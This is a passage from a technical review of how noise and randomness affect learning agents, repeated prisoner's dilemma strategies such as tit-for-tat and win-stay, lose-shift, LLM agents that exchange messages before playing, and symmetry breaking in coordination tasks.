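This average is negative when α is above about 2.68. For these values, the rule is chaotic without noise but becomes orderly when the noise is strong enough. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) is the case α = 2 in different units. Its average is about +0.39, so Nisoli's result does not apply to it.

Many applied studies have reported related effects, but *Efficient computation of stationary measures and the Lyapunov Landscape* (2025) notes that few have included mathematical proofs. Noise can also have the opposite effect and make an orderly system chaotic. The proofs by Nisoli and by Galatolo and colleagues concern single-variable systems, so they do not show that raising the temperature would stabilise a group of language models.

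A negative divergence rate also does not mean that a forecaster can predict the system's exact path. The rate compares two runs that start differently but receive the same random kicks. If a forecaster knew all the kicks, a small error in the starting state would fade, but without knowing the future kicks, they may still be unable to say where the system will go. Two copies of a group of agents receive the same kicks only if their random draws match, for example because they use the same seeds. If the agents in each copy sample independently, new differences keep appearing even as old ones fade.

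## Noise in agents that learn at the same time

Most of the agents described so far follow fixed rules during a run. Agents that learn change their rules, and each agent's improvement changes the problem the others are trying to solve. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive, call this the moving-target problem. Exploration, in which agents deliberately choose actions partly at random, changes the average path of learning. Agents also judge actions from limited experience, and the resulting sampling error scatters individual runs around that path.

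### Endless cycling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. When player 1 favours heads, player 2 does better with tails. Once player 2 switches to tails, player 1 does better with tails too, and player 2 then does better with heads. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both players show each side half the time.

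Replicator dynamics is the standard model of such adjustment. Biologists use it for populations in which successful strategies spread, but it also describes the average path of some learning algorithms that take very small steps:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Here xᵢ is the probability of action i, rᵢ is its expected reward, and r̄ is the average reward of the agent's current strategy. If x and y are the two players' probabilities of showing heads, matching pennies gives

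dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2) and dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2).

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant under these equations, so the players circle the equilibrium, never getting closer to it. A small disturbance moves them permanently to a slightly different loop.

### How exploration ends the cycle

In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ of the value of each action. The simplest version moves every estimate a small fraction α of the way towards the action's current reward:

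Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + αrᵢ.

With Boltzmann exploration, the agent then chooses an action by the softmax formula that language models use for tokens, with the estimates Qᵢ in place of the logits. T is now the exploration rate. For small α, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, describe the average path by

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[rᵢ − r̄ + T Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)].

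The last part, the entropy term, raises the probability of rarely chosen actions and lowers that of frequently chosen ones. It arises because old estimates fade. Under the softmax formula, Qᵢ equals T ln xᵢ plus a constant shared by all actions, so the loss of αQᵢ at each update contributes a term proportional to −T ln xᵢ.

In matching pennies, this pull turns the closed loops into inward spirals. Near the equilibrium, the players still circle it once every 2π units of time, but their distance from it shrinks as e^(−Tt). After one round, about 53% of the distance remains at T = 0.1 and about 4% at T = 0.5. For any T above zero, the players converge to the equilibrium from any starting point where each has some chance of showing either side of the coin. Although each exploratory choice is random, exploration exerts a steady pull on the average path that is the same in every run.

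The drawback is that agents generally settle away from their best replies. They reach a quantal response equilibrium, where each action has probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/T), so inferior actions keep some probability. In matching pennies the agents lose nothing by this, because the game's symmetry keeps the equilibrium at one half. They do lose points in a prisoner's dilemma from *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025), where two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets 0. Defection always earns more, but at T = 1 the agents cooperate about 23% of the time in equilibrium. Each earns about 0.28 points less per round than it would by always defecting against the same opponent. Both still earn more than at mutual defection, because each benefits when the other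 cooperates. In other games, departures from best replies can hurt both agents.

### Exploration and the number of neighbours

Researchers used to associate unstable learning with large groups. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) found that, in games where every player interacted with every other, cycles, chaos and other complex behaviour became more likely as the number of players grew. According to *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), agents reach an equilibrium in any game if they all explore enough, but that does not help if a large group must explore so much that its members choose almost at random.

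Hussain and Belardinelli separated the effect of group size from the effect of how many neighbours each agent has. They gave every agent the same number of neighbours and had each pair of neighbours play a game with randomly drawn payoffs. The correlation between the two players' payoffs ranged from −1, which makes the game zero-sum, to 0. Their condition for instability depends on the number of neighbours but not on the number of agents, though it is exact only for games with infinitely many actions. Simulations with 50 actions per agent were consistent with this. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the exploration rate needed for all games to settle did not depend on the number of agents. In fully connected groups, the required rate rose as the group grew. Games closer to zero-sum needed less exploration to settle.

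This result depends partly on how the games add up rewards. An agent receives the sum of its payoffs from all neighbours, so more neighbours also mean larger rewards relative to T. With uncorrelated payoffs, the condition implies that the required exploration rate grows as the square root of the number of neighbours. If agents received the average payoff instead, the required rate would fall as neighbours were added, because the random payoffs would partly cancel out.

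Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the work to random networks in which all linked pairs play the same game. Learning is certain to converge to a single equilibrium if

T > δρ,

where δ measures how far the game is from zero-sum and ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, measures how connected the network is. On a ring ρ is 2, in a fully connected group it is N − 1, and in a large random network it is close to the average number of neighbours. One of their games is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives one player 0.5 points and costs the other 0.3, so δ is 0.2. Convergence is then guaranteed for T above 0.4 on a ring of any size, but only above 9.8 in a fully connected group of 50.

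The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so agents may also settle at lower exploration rates. In simulations of this game, groups of more than 150 agents settled at rates below 2 when each pair had a 5% chance of being linked. With a 75% chance, learning could fail with as few as 25 agents. Agents in less connected parts of a network settled at lower exploration rates, so a designer might not need to give every agent the rate that the best-connected agents require.

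### Algorithms that do not follow the average equations

An algorithm follows these equations only if it satisfies their assumptions. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, derived noise-free equations by letting agents interact infinitely often between updates, so that they learn from exact averages without sampling error. The method also works when the agents' actions change their environment.

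Barfuss and colleagues applied it to a version of matching pennies in which one player's choices determine when the two players swap roles. They tested all four combinations of a high or low learning rate and a high or low discount factor, which is the weight an agent gives to future rewards. Q-learning settled in three of the four settings and cycled when the learning rate was high and the discount factor low. An actor-critic learner, which judges actions against a separate estimate of how good its situation is, appeared chaotic in three settings. In the remaining setting, it got stuck in a state where one player won every round.

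Both algorithms choose actions with the softmax formula, so random choice alone does not make learning stable. An actor-critic learner's scores for its actions, unlike the other algorithm's, do not fade, so its equation has no entropy term.

Ordinary Q-learning can also depart from the equations. It updates only the estimate for the action the agent has just taken, whereas the equation with the entropy term treats all estimates as changing at the same pace. Goll and colleagues simulated two ordinary Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. The standard equations predict that both agents will reach 23% cooperation within a few hundred steps. In one run, the agents stayed in a lopsided state for about 70,000 steps, then began to oscillate and never settled. In another, they appeared for about two million steps to have learned to cooperate, before falling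 into the same lopsided state and then oscillating in the same way.

The oscillation arises because an agent that nearly always defects rarely updates its estimate for cooperation. That estimate lags behind changes in the other agent's behaviour, and when it finally catches up, the other agent has to adapt in turn. To include this effect, Goll and colleagues multiplied each update by the probability of taking the action:

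average change in Qᵢ = αxᵢ(rᵢ + γ maxⱼ Qⱼ − Qᵢ),

where γ is the discount factor. The resting strategy is the same as before, but at T = 1 it is stable only if γ is below about 0.75. For somewhat higher values, even a tiny difference between the agents leads to lasting oscillation. Noise is not the cause, since this equation has none.

An engineer can restore the simpler behaviour by making larger updates for rarely chosen actions, a method called frequency-adjusted Q-learning. The engineer can also have agents collect many interactions before each update. According to Goll and colleagues, the noise-free equations match these batch learners well with batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 interactions, but not with smaller ones.

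### Oscillations kept alive by noise

Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, studied what happens when agents learn from small batches. Two players each watch K of the other's moves and then update a score for every action:

new qᵢ = (1 − m)qᵢ + rᵢ + ξᵢ/√K.

Here m is the fraction of the old score that a player forgets, rᵢ is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy, and ξᵢ/√K is the random error from seeing only K moves. Players choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βqᵢ).

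In the prisoner's dilemma, this error only scatters runs around the noise-free resting point, and the scatter shrinks as 1/√K. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1 and m = 0.01, noise-free players spiral into the equilibrium, where they choose each action a third of the time. Each turn of the spiral takes about 108 updates and reduces the deviation to about 41% of its previous size. But when Galla's players saw only ten moves per update, the error kept them oscillating indefinitely.

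Such an oscillation is called a quasi-cycle. Each sampling error pushes the players off the equilibrium, and they start to spiral back, but new errors arrive before the effects of earlier ones fade. Errors that happen to push in the direction of the rotation add up. With these values of β and m, the typical deviation is nearly eight times the size of a single update's disturbance. Galla calculated the expected strength of the oscillation at each frequency, and simulations closely matched his predictions even for small batches.

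A forecaster can therefore predict the length of a quasi-cycle but not its timing. Knowing where the players are in the cycle helps for only a round or two, after which new errors dominate. Averaging many runs would make the players appear to have settled, because the runs are at different points in the cycle and their oscillations cancel out.

Changing the batch size K can distinguish a quasi-cycle from a cycle that exists without noise. A quasi-cycle shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, whereas an ordinary cycle keeps its size once the batches are large enough. The test can mislead, because larger batches can also change the average dynamics. Goll and colleagues, for example, studied ordinary Q-learners in which noise did not cause the oscillation. Large batches would still remove it, because they would update all actions together.

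If the forgetting parameter m is below 1 − √(1 − β²/3), or about 0.0017 for β = 0.1, players spiral outwards even without noise, because each update overshoots slightly. Sampling error then speeds up the outward drift.

Other learning rules also produce quasi-cycles. In *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011) examined matching pennies with a rule that pulls players towards their own past strategies so that they converge. When the players had to infer each other's strategies from a sample of observed moves, sampling error made them oscillate instead. It also meant that if they learned at different speeds, one could win more than it lost in the long run, although both would break even at the equilibrium. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) reports similar oscillations among players deciding whether to contribute to a shared good.

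### Chaos in learning

Learning can be hard to predict even without sampling error. In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in the replicator dynamics of two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Leonte and colleagues later placed this game on networks.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such cases were exceptional. They gave two players 50 possible moves each, drew the payoffs at random and modelled the learning with noise-free equations. Depending on the parameters, the players settled, cycled or behaved chaotically. They tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and the players had short memories. Chaos was common when the two players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. In one chaotic run, moves that were highly probable during short bursts had probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷² at other times.

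The more quantities vary independently, the less useful past behaviour is for prediction. If only a few do, an observer can search the record for moments that resemble the present and see what happened next. In many of Galla and Farmer's games, there were so many that finding a close match would take an impractical amount of data. An observer would therefore find the behaviour almost indistinguishable from noise, even though it was fully determined.

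These results describe random games, and a particular game may behave differently. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that learning can be chaotic even when each player has only two moves. Forgetting again made learning more stable in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022). When agents gave less weight to old experience, they had to respond much more strongly to differences in payoff before chaos began.

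### Measuring real training runs

A training curve that keeps swinging up and down could reflect an ordinary cycle, a quasi-cycle or chaos. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to tell these apart using data from real learning algorithms. They describe two learning agents by a pair of coupled equations:

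θ¹ₕ₊₁ = g¹(θ¹ₕ, f(sₜ, a¹ₜ, a²ₜ), a¹ₜ) + νₕ

θ²ₕ₊₁ = g²(θ²ₕ, f(sₜ, a¹ₜ, a²ₜ), a²ₜ) + νₕ.

Here θ¹ₕ is the first agent's parameters after h updates, g¹ is its learning rule, and a¹ₜ is its action, which depends on its parameters. The function f gives the environment's next state from sₜ and both agents' actions, so each agent's learning affects the other's. The term νₕ combines the randomness of exploration, the environment and the training updates.

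Collecting all the noise in one added term is a simplification, because exploration also changes the average dynamics, as the entropy term shows, which added noise with mean zero would not capture. The equations also use the same νₕ for both agents, although agents that explore independently would each have their own. Neither simplification affects the measurements, because Rudd-Jones and colleagues ran the algorithms instead of solving the equations.

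They used four two-player games: the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, the stag hunt and chicken, in which two aggressive players both do badly but a lone aggressor does best. They also tested Simple Spread, where three agents must cover different landmarks without colliding. The algorithms were Q-learning with a table of estimates, a policy-gradient method that adjusts action probabilities directly, and independent deep Q-networks, in which each agent's estimates come from its own neural network. They characterised the long-run behaviour with four measures:

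- **Spread** is the overall size of the variation in the agents' parameters, including how they vary together.
- **The divergence rate** shows how quickly similar states move apart. The researchers found moments in a run when the parameters were nearly the same and tracked what happened next.
- **The correlation dimension** is near 0 if the agents stay at a point and near 1 if they follow a loop. A fractional value above 1 can indicate chaos.
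- **Recurrence plots** mark every pair of times at which the agents were in nearly the same state. Evenly spaced diagonal lines indicate a regular cycle.

The table gives the rounded results, based on eight random seeds, from the largest spread to the smallest.

| Game | Spread | Divergence rate | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 2.35 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| Stag hunt | 0.55 | about 0 | 0.63 |
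| Chicken | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |

Matching pennies is clearly the least settled game. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret its values as cycling and those of the prisoner's dilemma as convergence. By their own criteria, though, a positive divergence rate suggests chaos, a rate near zero suggests a cycle, and convergence should give a negative rate. As with the committees of language models, fresh noise can also raise the measured rate even if the learning rule brings similar states together. The measures are therefore safer for comparing games or settings than for diagnosing chaos in a single system.

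The paper also gives values for Simple Spread, but its earlier version, *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025), gives the same values for a different game, Overcooked. It is unclear which game the values are for.

### Where training departed from replicator dynamics

With small learning rates, table-based Q-learning and the policy-gradient method stayed close to the replicator equations. Deep Q-networks departed from them in three games:

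- In matching pennies, the agents moved outwards in rapidly growing loops instead of circling at a constant distance.
- In chicken, they drifted towards aggression against the direction that the equations predict.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, most runs ended near mutual defection, as predicted, but some ended in the opposite corner, which for the payoffs used is mutual cooperation.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute the first two departures to the neural networks, the random training updates and other features that the equations omit. But noise may not be the main reason the loops grow. The replicator equations give closed loops only if learning steps are infinitely small, and Galla's noise-free players also spiralled outwards when they took finite steps and forgot too little. Repeating the runs with larger training batches but the same step size would help show how much of the growth comes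 from noise.

The cooperative runs may not have reached their final state either. The recurrence plots cover about 14,000 time steps, whereas the Q-learners in Goll and colleagues' simulation stopped cooperating only after about two million. The algorithms differ, so a similar late change is only a possibility, but 14,000 steps are too few to rule it out.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues also tested how sensitive deep Q-networks were to two settings in matching pennies. One was the final exploration rate, which is how often agents choose at random at the end of training instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value. With no final exploration, the agents settled at a fixed point. A little exploration led to cycles, and more exploration made the pattern less regular.

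This is consistent with the stabilising effect of Boltzmann exploration, because occasional random choices do not create the same entropy term. The agents without exploration had not necessarily learned to play well. If their estimates stop changing, each agent keeps showing the same side of the coin, and one of them loses every round. A measure of stability therefore has to be interpreted together with the rewards.

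Raising the other setting, the discount factor, towards 1 reduced cycling in matching pennies. Barfuss and colleagues also found that raising it reduced cycling in their two-role version of the game when the learning rate was high. But in the prisoner's dilemma that Goll and colleagues studied, a higher discount factor caused the oscillation. Engineers therefore have to retest a stable setting in each new game.

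## How mistakes affect cooperation between repeated partners

Agents that learn react to each other over many updates, but two agents with fixed rules can react from one round to the next if each bases its move on the other's last move. A mistake by one agent then changes what both do afterwards, and the effect can continue long after the mistake.

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players choose in every round whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player again gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. These are the most common payoffs in the literature, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024). Defecting earns more in any single round, but cooperation can earn more over many rounds because each player can punish a defection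 later.

Players can make two kinds of mistake. In a mistake of action, a player means to cooperate but defects, for example when an agent calls the wrong tool. Both players then see the same defection. In a mistake of perception, a player reads its partner's cooperation as a defection, perhaps because a message arrived late or garbled. The two players then have different records of the game, and some ways of repairing cooperation fail when the records differ.

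### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Two tit-for-tat players who never err cooperate forever. Suppose player 1 defects by mistake in round 4:

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
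| Player 1 | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C |
| Player 2 | C | C | D | C | D |

Player 2 retaliates in round 5, player 1 retaliates against that in round 6, and so on. Each player alternately gets 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round. A mistake in perception starts the same sequence one round later.

The alternation continues until one player makes another mistake, which is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to produce mutual defection. A mistake during mutual defection leads back to alternation. In the long run, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection.

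The four joint outcomes (CC, CD, DC and DD) are therefore equally common. To check this for any error rate ε strictly between 0 and 1, consider how a particular outcome can arise. From one of the four previous outcomes it requires no mistake, which has probability (1 − ε)². From two others it requires one particular player to err, with probability ε(1 − ε) each, and from the last it requires both to err, with probability ε². These probabilities add up to 1, so if all four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Because mistakes connect all four, the pair approaches this even distribution from any start. The average payoff is

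(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the same result for general payoffs, and the error rate does not appear in it. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) had already shown that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even when noise is arbitrarily low.

The error rate determines how soon the damage appears. Each move is a copy of a copy of an opening C, and every copy has a chance ε of being wrong. A player therefore cooperates in round t with probability ½[1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ], which gives these expected payoffs:

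| Error rate | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1% | 2.90 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| 0.1% | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.38 |

A tit-for-tat pair leaves each of its three patterns after a single mistake, so rarer mistakes lengthen its stays in all three by the same factor and do not change the share of time it spends in each. In the stag hunt, by contrast, leaving one state took more simultaneous mistakes than leaving the other. A ten-round test at an error rate of 0.1% would make tit-for-tat look almost perfect, because most such tests would end before any mistake occurred.

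The result also depends on whether players move simultaneously or in turn. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) examines players who move in turn. One mistake between two tit-for-tat players leads to continuous mutual defection, because each player answers a defection before the other has made a cooperative move. With rare mistakes, the pair spends half its time cooperating and half defecting, for an average payoff of about 2. Many LLM agents act in turn, so this may be the more relevant case for them.

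### Axelrod's tournament with deliberate errors

In a tournament, tit-for-tat meets many other rules, including some that repair mistakes. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980s code for all 63 entries running again. They repeated the error-free tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which can break out of alternating retaliation, won 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so different random draws might have produced another winner.

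Knight and colleagues then flipped each intended move with a probability of 1%. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's entry came 10th, and tit-for-tat finished below it. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, because many would have built in more forgiveness if the rules had mentioned errors.

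### Generosity

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity to tit-for-tat. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. A higher q ends retaliation sooner, but if q is too high, the partner gains by defecting.

Suppose a partner defects once and then returns to cooperation. The defection gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the partner then gets 0 instead of 3. The defection brings no net gain if

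2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3.

If a player forgives each defection with probability q, a partner who always defects gets 5 points when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. This is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if q is at most 1/2. A stricter limit of 1/3 also applies, so a player can forgive one defection in three without giving anyone a reason to defect.

With q = 1/3, each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, so a mistake leads to three defections on average, counting the mistake itself. At an error rate of 1%, two such players average 2.97 points.

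The weakness of generosity is that it also benefits players who will never cooperate. An unconditional defector earns 2.33 per round against generous tit-for-tat but only 1 against ordinary tit-for-tat, while the generous player's own payoff falls from 1 to 0.67. A partner who could earn 3 by cooperating would still do worse by always defecting, which fits Molander's conclusion that some generosity does not invite exploitation. But generosity helps defectors who are already in the population. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise.

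### Contrition

Wu and Axelrod found that a contrite version of tit-for-tat was even more effective against players that had adapted. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the partner's retaliation without retaliating in turn. The pair therefore returns to mutual cooperation after two defections, the mistake and the retaliation (DC, CD, CC). An unconditional defector gains nothing from this, because the contrite player forgives only punishment that it provoked.

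Contrition works only if a player knows that it made the mistake. If player 1 misreads a cooperative move as a defection, it retaliates and considers this justified. Player 2 sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates. Player 1 sees this as a second unprovoked defection, and the players keep retaliating alternately, as they would under tit-for-tat. Contrition also repairs only a player's own mistakes. If an ordinary tit-for-tat partner errs, the contrite player retaliates, the partner copies the retaliation, and the same alternation starts.

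An LLM agent could be contrite about a failed tool call if its log recorded both the intended action and the actual one. If the log recorded only the actual action, the agent could not use it to tell a mistake from a choice.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, which Wu and Axelrod call Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. After a mistaken defection, the player who erred gets 5 and defects again, while the partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Players don't need to know who was at fault, and the rule also recovers from mistakes of perception.

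The table compares pairs of players who use the same rule and make mistakes of action 1% of the time. The last column is for play without mistakes.

| Rule | Sequence after one mistake | Average payoff | What an unconditional defector earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, … | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous, q = 1/3 | Three defections on average | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Contrite | DC, CD, CC | 2.98 | 1 |
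| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC, DD, CC | 2.95 | 3 |

Win-stay, lose-shift loses slightly more while recovering from a mistake because it passes through mutual defection. Its larger problem, shown in the last column, is how it does against an unconditional defector. It gets 0 or 1 every round and therefore keeps switching, so the defector gets 5 every second round. With these payoffs the defector averages exactly 3, as much as each of two cooperators. Mistakes give the defector a slight advantage, since by Imhof and colleagues' formulas it averages 2.985 at an error rate of 1%, while two win-stay, lose-shift players average 2.95 each.

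This may explain part of a disagreement in the literature. Wu and Axelrod concluded that Pavlov is not robust. Imhof and colleagues cite simulations by Nowak and Sigmund from 1993 in which it usually outcompeted tit-for-tat, and their own analysis also favours it in some conditions. They studied populations in which successful rules spread and players occasionally switch to a random rule. A cooperator pays a cost of 1 to give the partner a benefit b. For 10,000 players, they calculated the long-run share of each rule:

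- With unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, defectors held 92% of the population at b = 2, and win-stay, lose-shift held 96.5% at b = 2.5.
- After they added generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, it held 49% at b = 2 and defectors held 46%. At b = 2.5, win-stay, lose-shift still held 93%.

In very large populations, the change comes at b = 2, where a defector playing against win-stay, lose-shift earns as much on average as a cooperator playing against another cooperator. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 lie on this boundary, so small differences in the payoffs or the opponents can reverse the result. Ordinary tit-for-tat never took over in these calculations, but its presence helped win-stay, lose-shift displace defectors.

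Recovery from a mistake also depends on whether players move in turn or simultaneously. Neill showed that when players move in turn, one mistake puts two win-stay, lose-shift players into a repeating six-move cycle with four defections. A rule called Firm But Fair, which defects only after it cooperated and its partner defected, recovers when players take turns but falls into alternating retaliation when they move simultaneously.

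### Language models that talk before they play

Language models vary in their behavior on their own, whereas programmed rules make mistakes only when an experimenter adds them. Two studies from 2026 tested whether communication makes the models' behavior more stable. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. In half of the experiments, each agent sent its partner one non-binding sentence before every move. The models were small versions of Granite 3.3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, run at a temperature of 0.8. The prompts presented the game neutrally or as one of five situations, such as business or teamwork, with 100 pairs for each combination.

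To measure stability, Lorè and Heydari averaged the cooperation rate over all agents in each round, drew a smooth curve through the ten averages, and calculated their typical distance from it. Messages reduced this distance significantly in 17 of 24 combinations of model and situation. For Qwen with the neutral prompt, it fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

An average over agents can hide what each one does. When a tit-for-tat pair alternates, one player cooperates in every round, so the average stays at 50% and the distance is zero. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, therefore counted how often each agent changed its move from one round to the next. They used the same models and number of rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages reduced switching for every model:

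| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Situations with a significant reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 95.2% | 23.6% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen | 85.2% | 13.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Falcon | 52.3% | 35.5% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma | 44.0% | 21.5% | 4 of 6 |

Most Granite and Qwen agents changed their move every round. Sampling noise alone cannot explain their switching rates, because independent random choices can produce a rate of at most 50%. Retaliation also seems unlikely. Lorè and colleagues checked two other games and found that most of the fully alternating pairs switched together, both choosing one action and then both the other, whereas tit-for-tat players who alternate choose opposite actions in each round. The models may simply avoid repeating their last answer, but the study did not test this. An agent that switches every round is easy to forecast, so a high switching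 rate does not mean low predictability.

### Where talking did not help

At temperature 0, messages removed most of the instability in Qwen and Granite but created some in Falcon and Gemma, which had been perfectly steady without messages. When the prompt described a social situation, messages raised Falcon's distance from the smooth curve from 0 to 0.43 and Gemma's from 0 to 0.05. In randomly linked networks of 50 agents, Qwen and Gemma were less stable with one-word messages than with no messages. The later study found five cases in which messages increased switching, all in games other than the prisoner's dilemma and all with social or team prompts.

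The content of a message explains only part of its effect. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games from all four payoff structures and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected switching rate by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, while unrelated sentences beginning "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the unrelated text had about the same effect as the real message. When the same text appeared to come from the partner, it increased expected switching in all four models.

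A message can also conflict with what the partner has just done. In another replay, the partner promised either to seek mutual benefit or to put its own score first. After the partner had chosen the action that is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish message led to more expected switching than the friendly one. After the other action, the friendly message led to more expected switching, by 24 points for Gemma and 13 for Granite. A friendly message after an accidental defection might therefore unsettle a partner instead of reassuring it. Both studies show how steady the agents are, but neither directly tested how they respond to accidental defections or whether they forgive them, because the researchers did not flip any moves during play.

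### Stable behaviour can be uncooperative

Neither measure of stability includes payoffs. The table shows both measures for four simple patterns, assuming that every pair in the experiment behaves the same way at the same time.

| Pattern | Payoff per round | Distance from smooth curve | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Both always defect | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Alternate out of step | 2.5 | 0 | 100% |
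| Alternate in step | 2 | about 0.5 | 100% |

Permanent defection scores perfectly on both measures and has the lowest payoff. Lorè and Heydari accept this, arguing that an operator can correct a consistently poor system more easily than one that oscillates. But an operator who selected agents only for low switching could replace a pair that alternates with a pair that always defects, and lose more than half of the payoff.

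In the later study, messages did make the agents more cooperative as well as steadier. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 42% to 72% of rounds, mutual defection fell from 25% to 8%, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74.

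## When randomness helps a group and uniformity harms it

Many tasks require agents to do different things, such as edit different files or use different servers. Two identical agents that start with the same move and both change it in every round will keep making the same move. Randomness can help with such tasks by breaking ties between identical agents, freeing a group from an arrangement that no member can improve alone, and spreading demand over a shared resource.

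### Breaking ties between identical agents

Suppose two copies of a program meet at a narrow doorway, and each can go or wait. If both follow the same deterministic rule and see the same thing, they will both go or both wait, however often they try. If each tosses its own coin instead, they choose differently half the time, so they need two attempts on average. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) defines symmetry breaking as the ability of agents that share a policy to behave differently even when they observe the same thing.

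Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculated how far this can go. If N agents draw independently from the same probabilities over K targets, the chance that they all pick different targets is highest when every target is equally likely. It is then

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If two agents each choose one of eight targets independently and uniformly at random, they choose different targets with probability 7/8. The same randomness hurts when both agents have to choose the same target, because they then succeed with probability only 1/8.

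Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of a language model ten steps to collect eight balls. In one version, two agents that picked the same ball got nothing. At temperature 0, no pair finished, even when the prompt named one agent Leader and the other Follower. Higher temperatures led the agents to pick different balls in some steps, but lowered their success in a version where both had to pick the same ball. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) similarly reports that two copies of a model do well in games that reward matching choices, but tend to duplicate each other's choice in games that reward different ones.

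### A little noise in a colouring game

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether noise can help a group of people get out of a poor arrangement. Each group occupied a network of 20 positions. Players chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time, but saw only their direct neighbours. The group won if it reached a state within five minutes where no two neighbours had the same colour.

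Players can get stuck even if everyone acts sensibly. A player whose neighbours already use all three colours will clash with someone whatever they choose. If no neighbour has a reason to change either, the conflict remains until somebody makes a choice that looks wrong locally.

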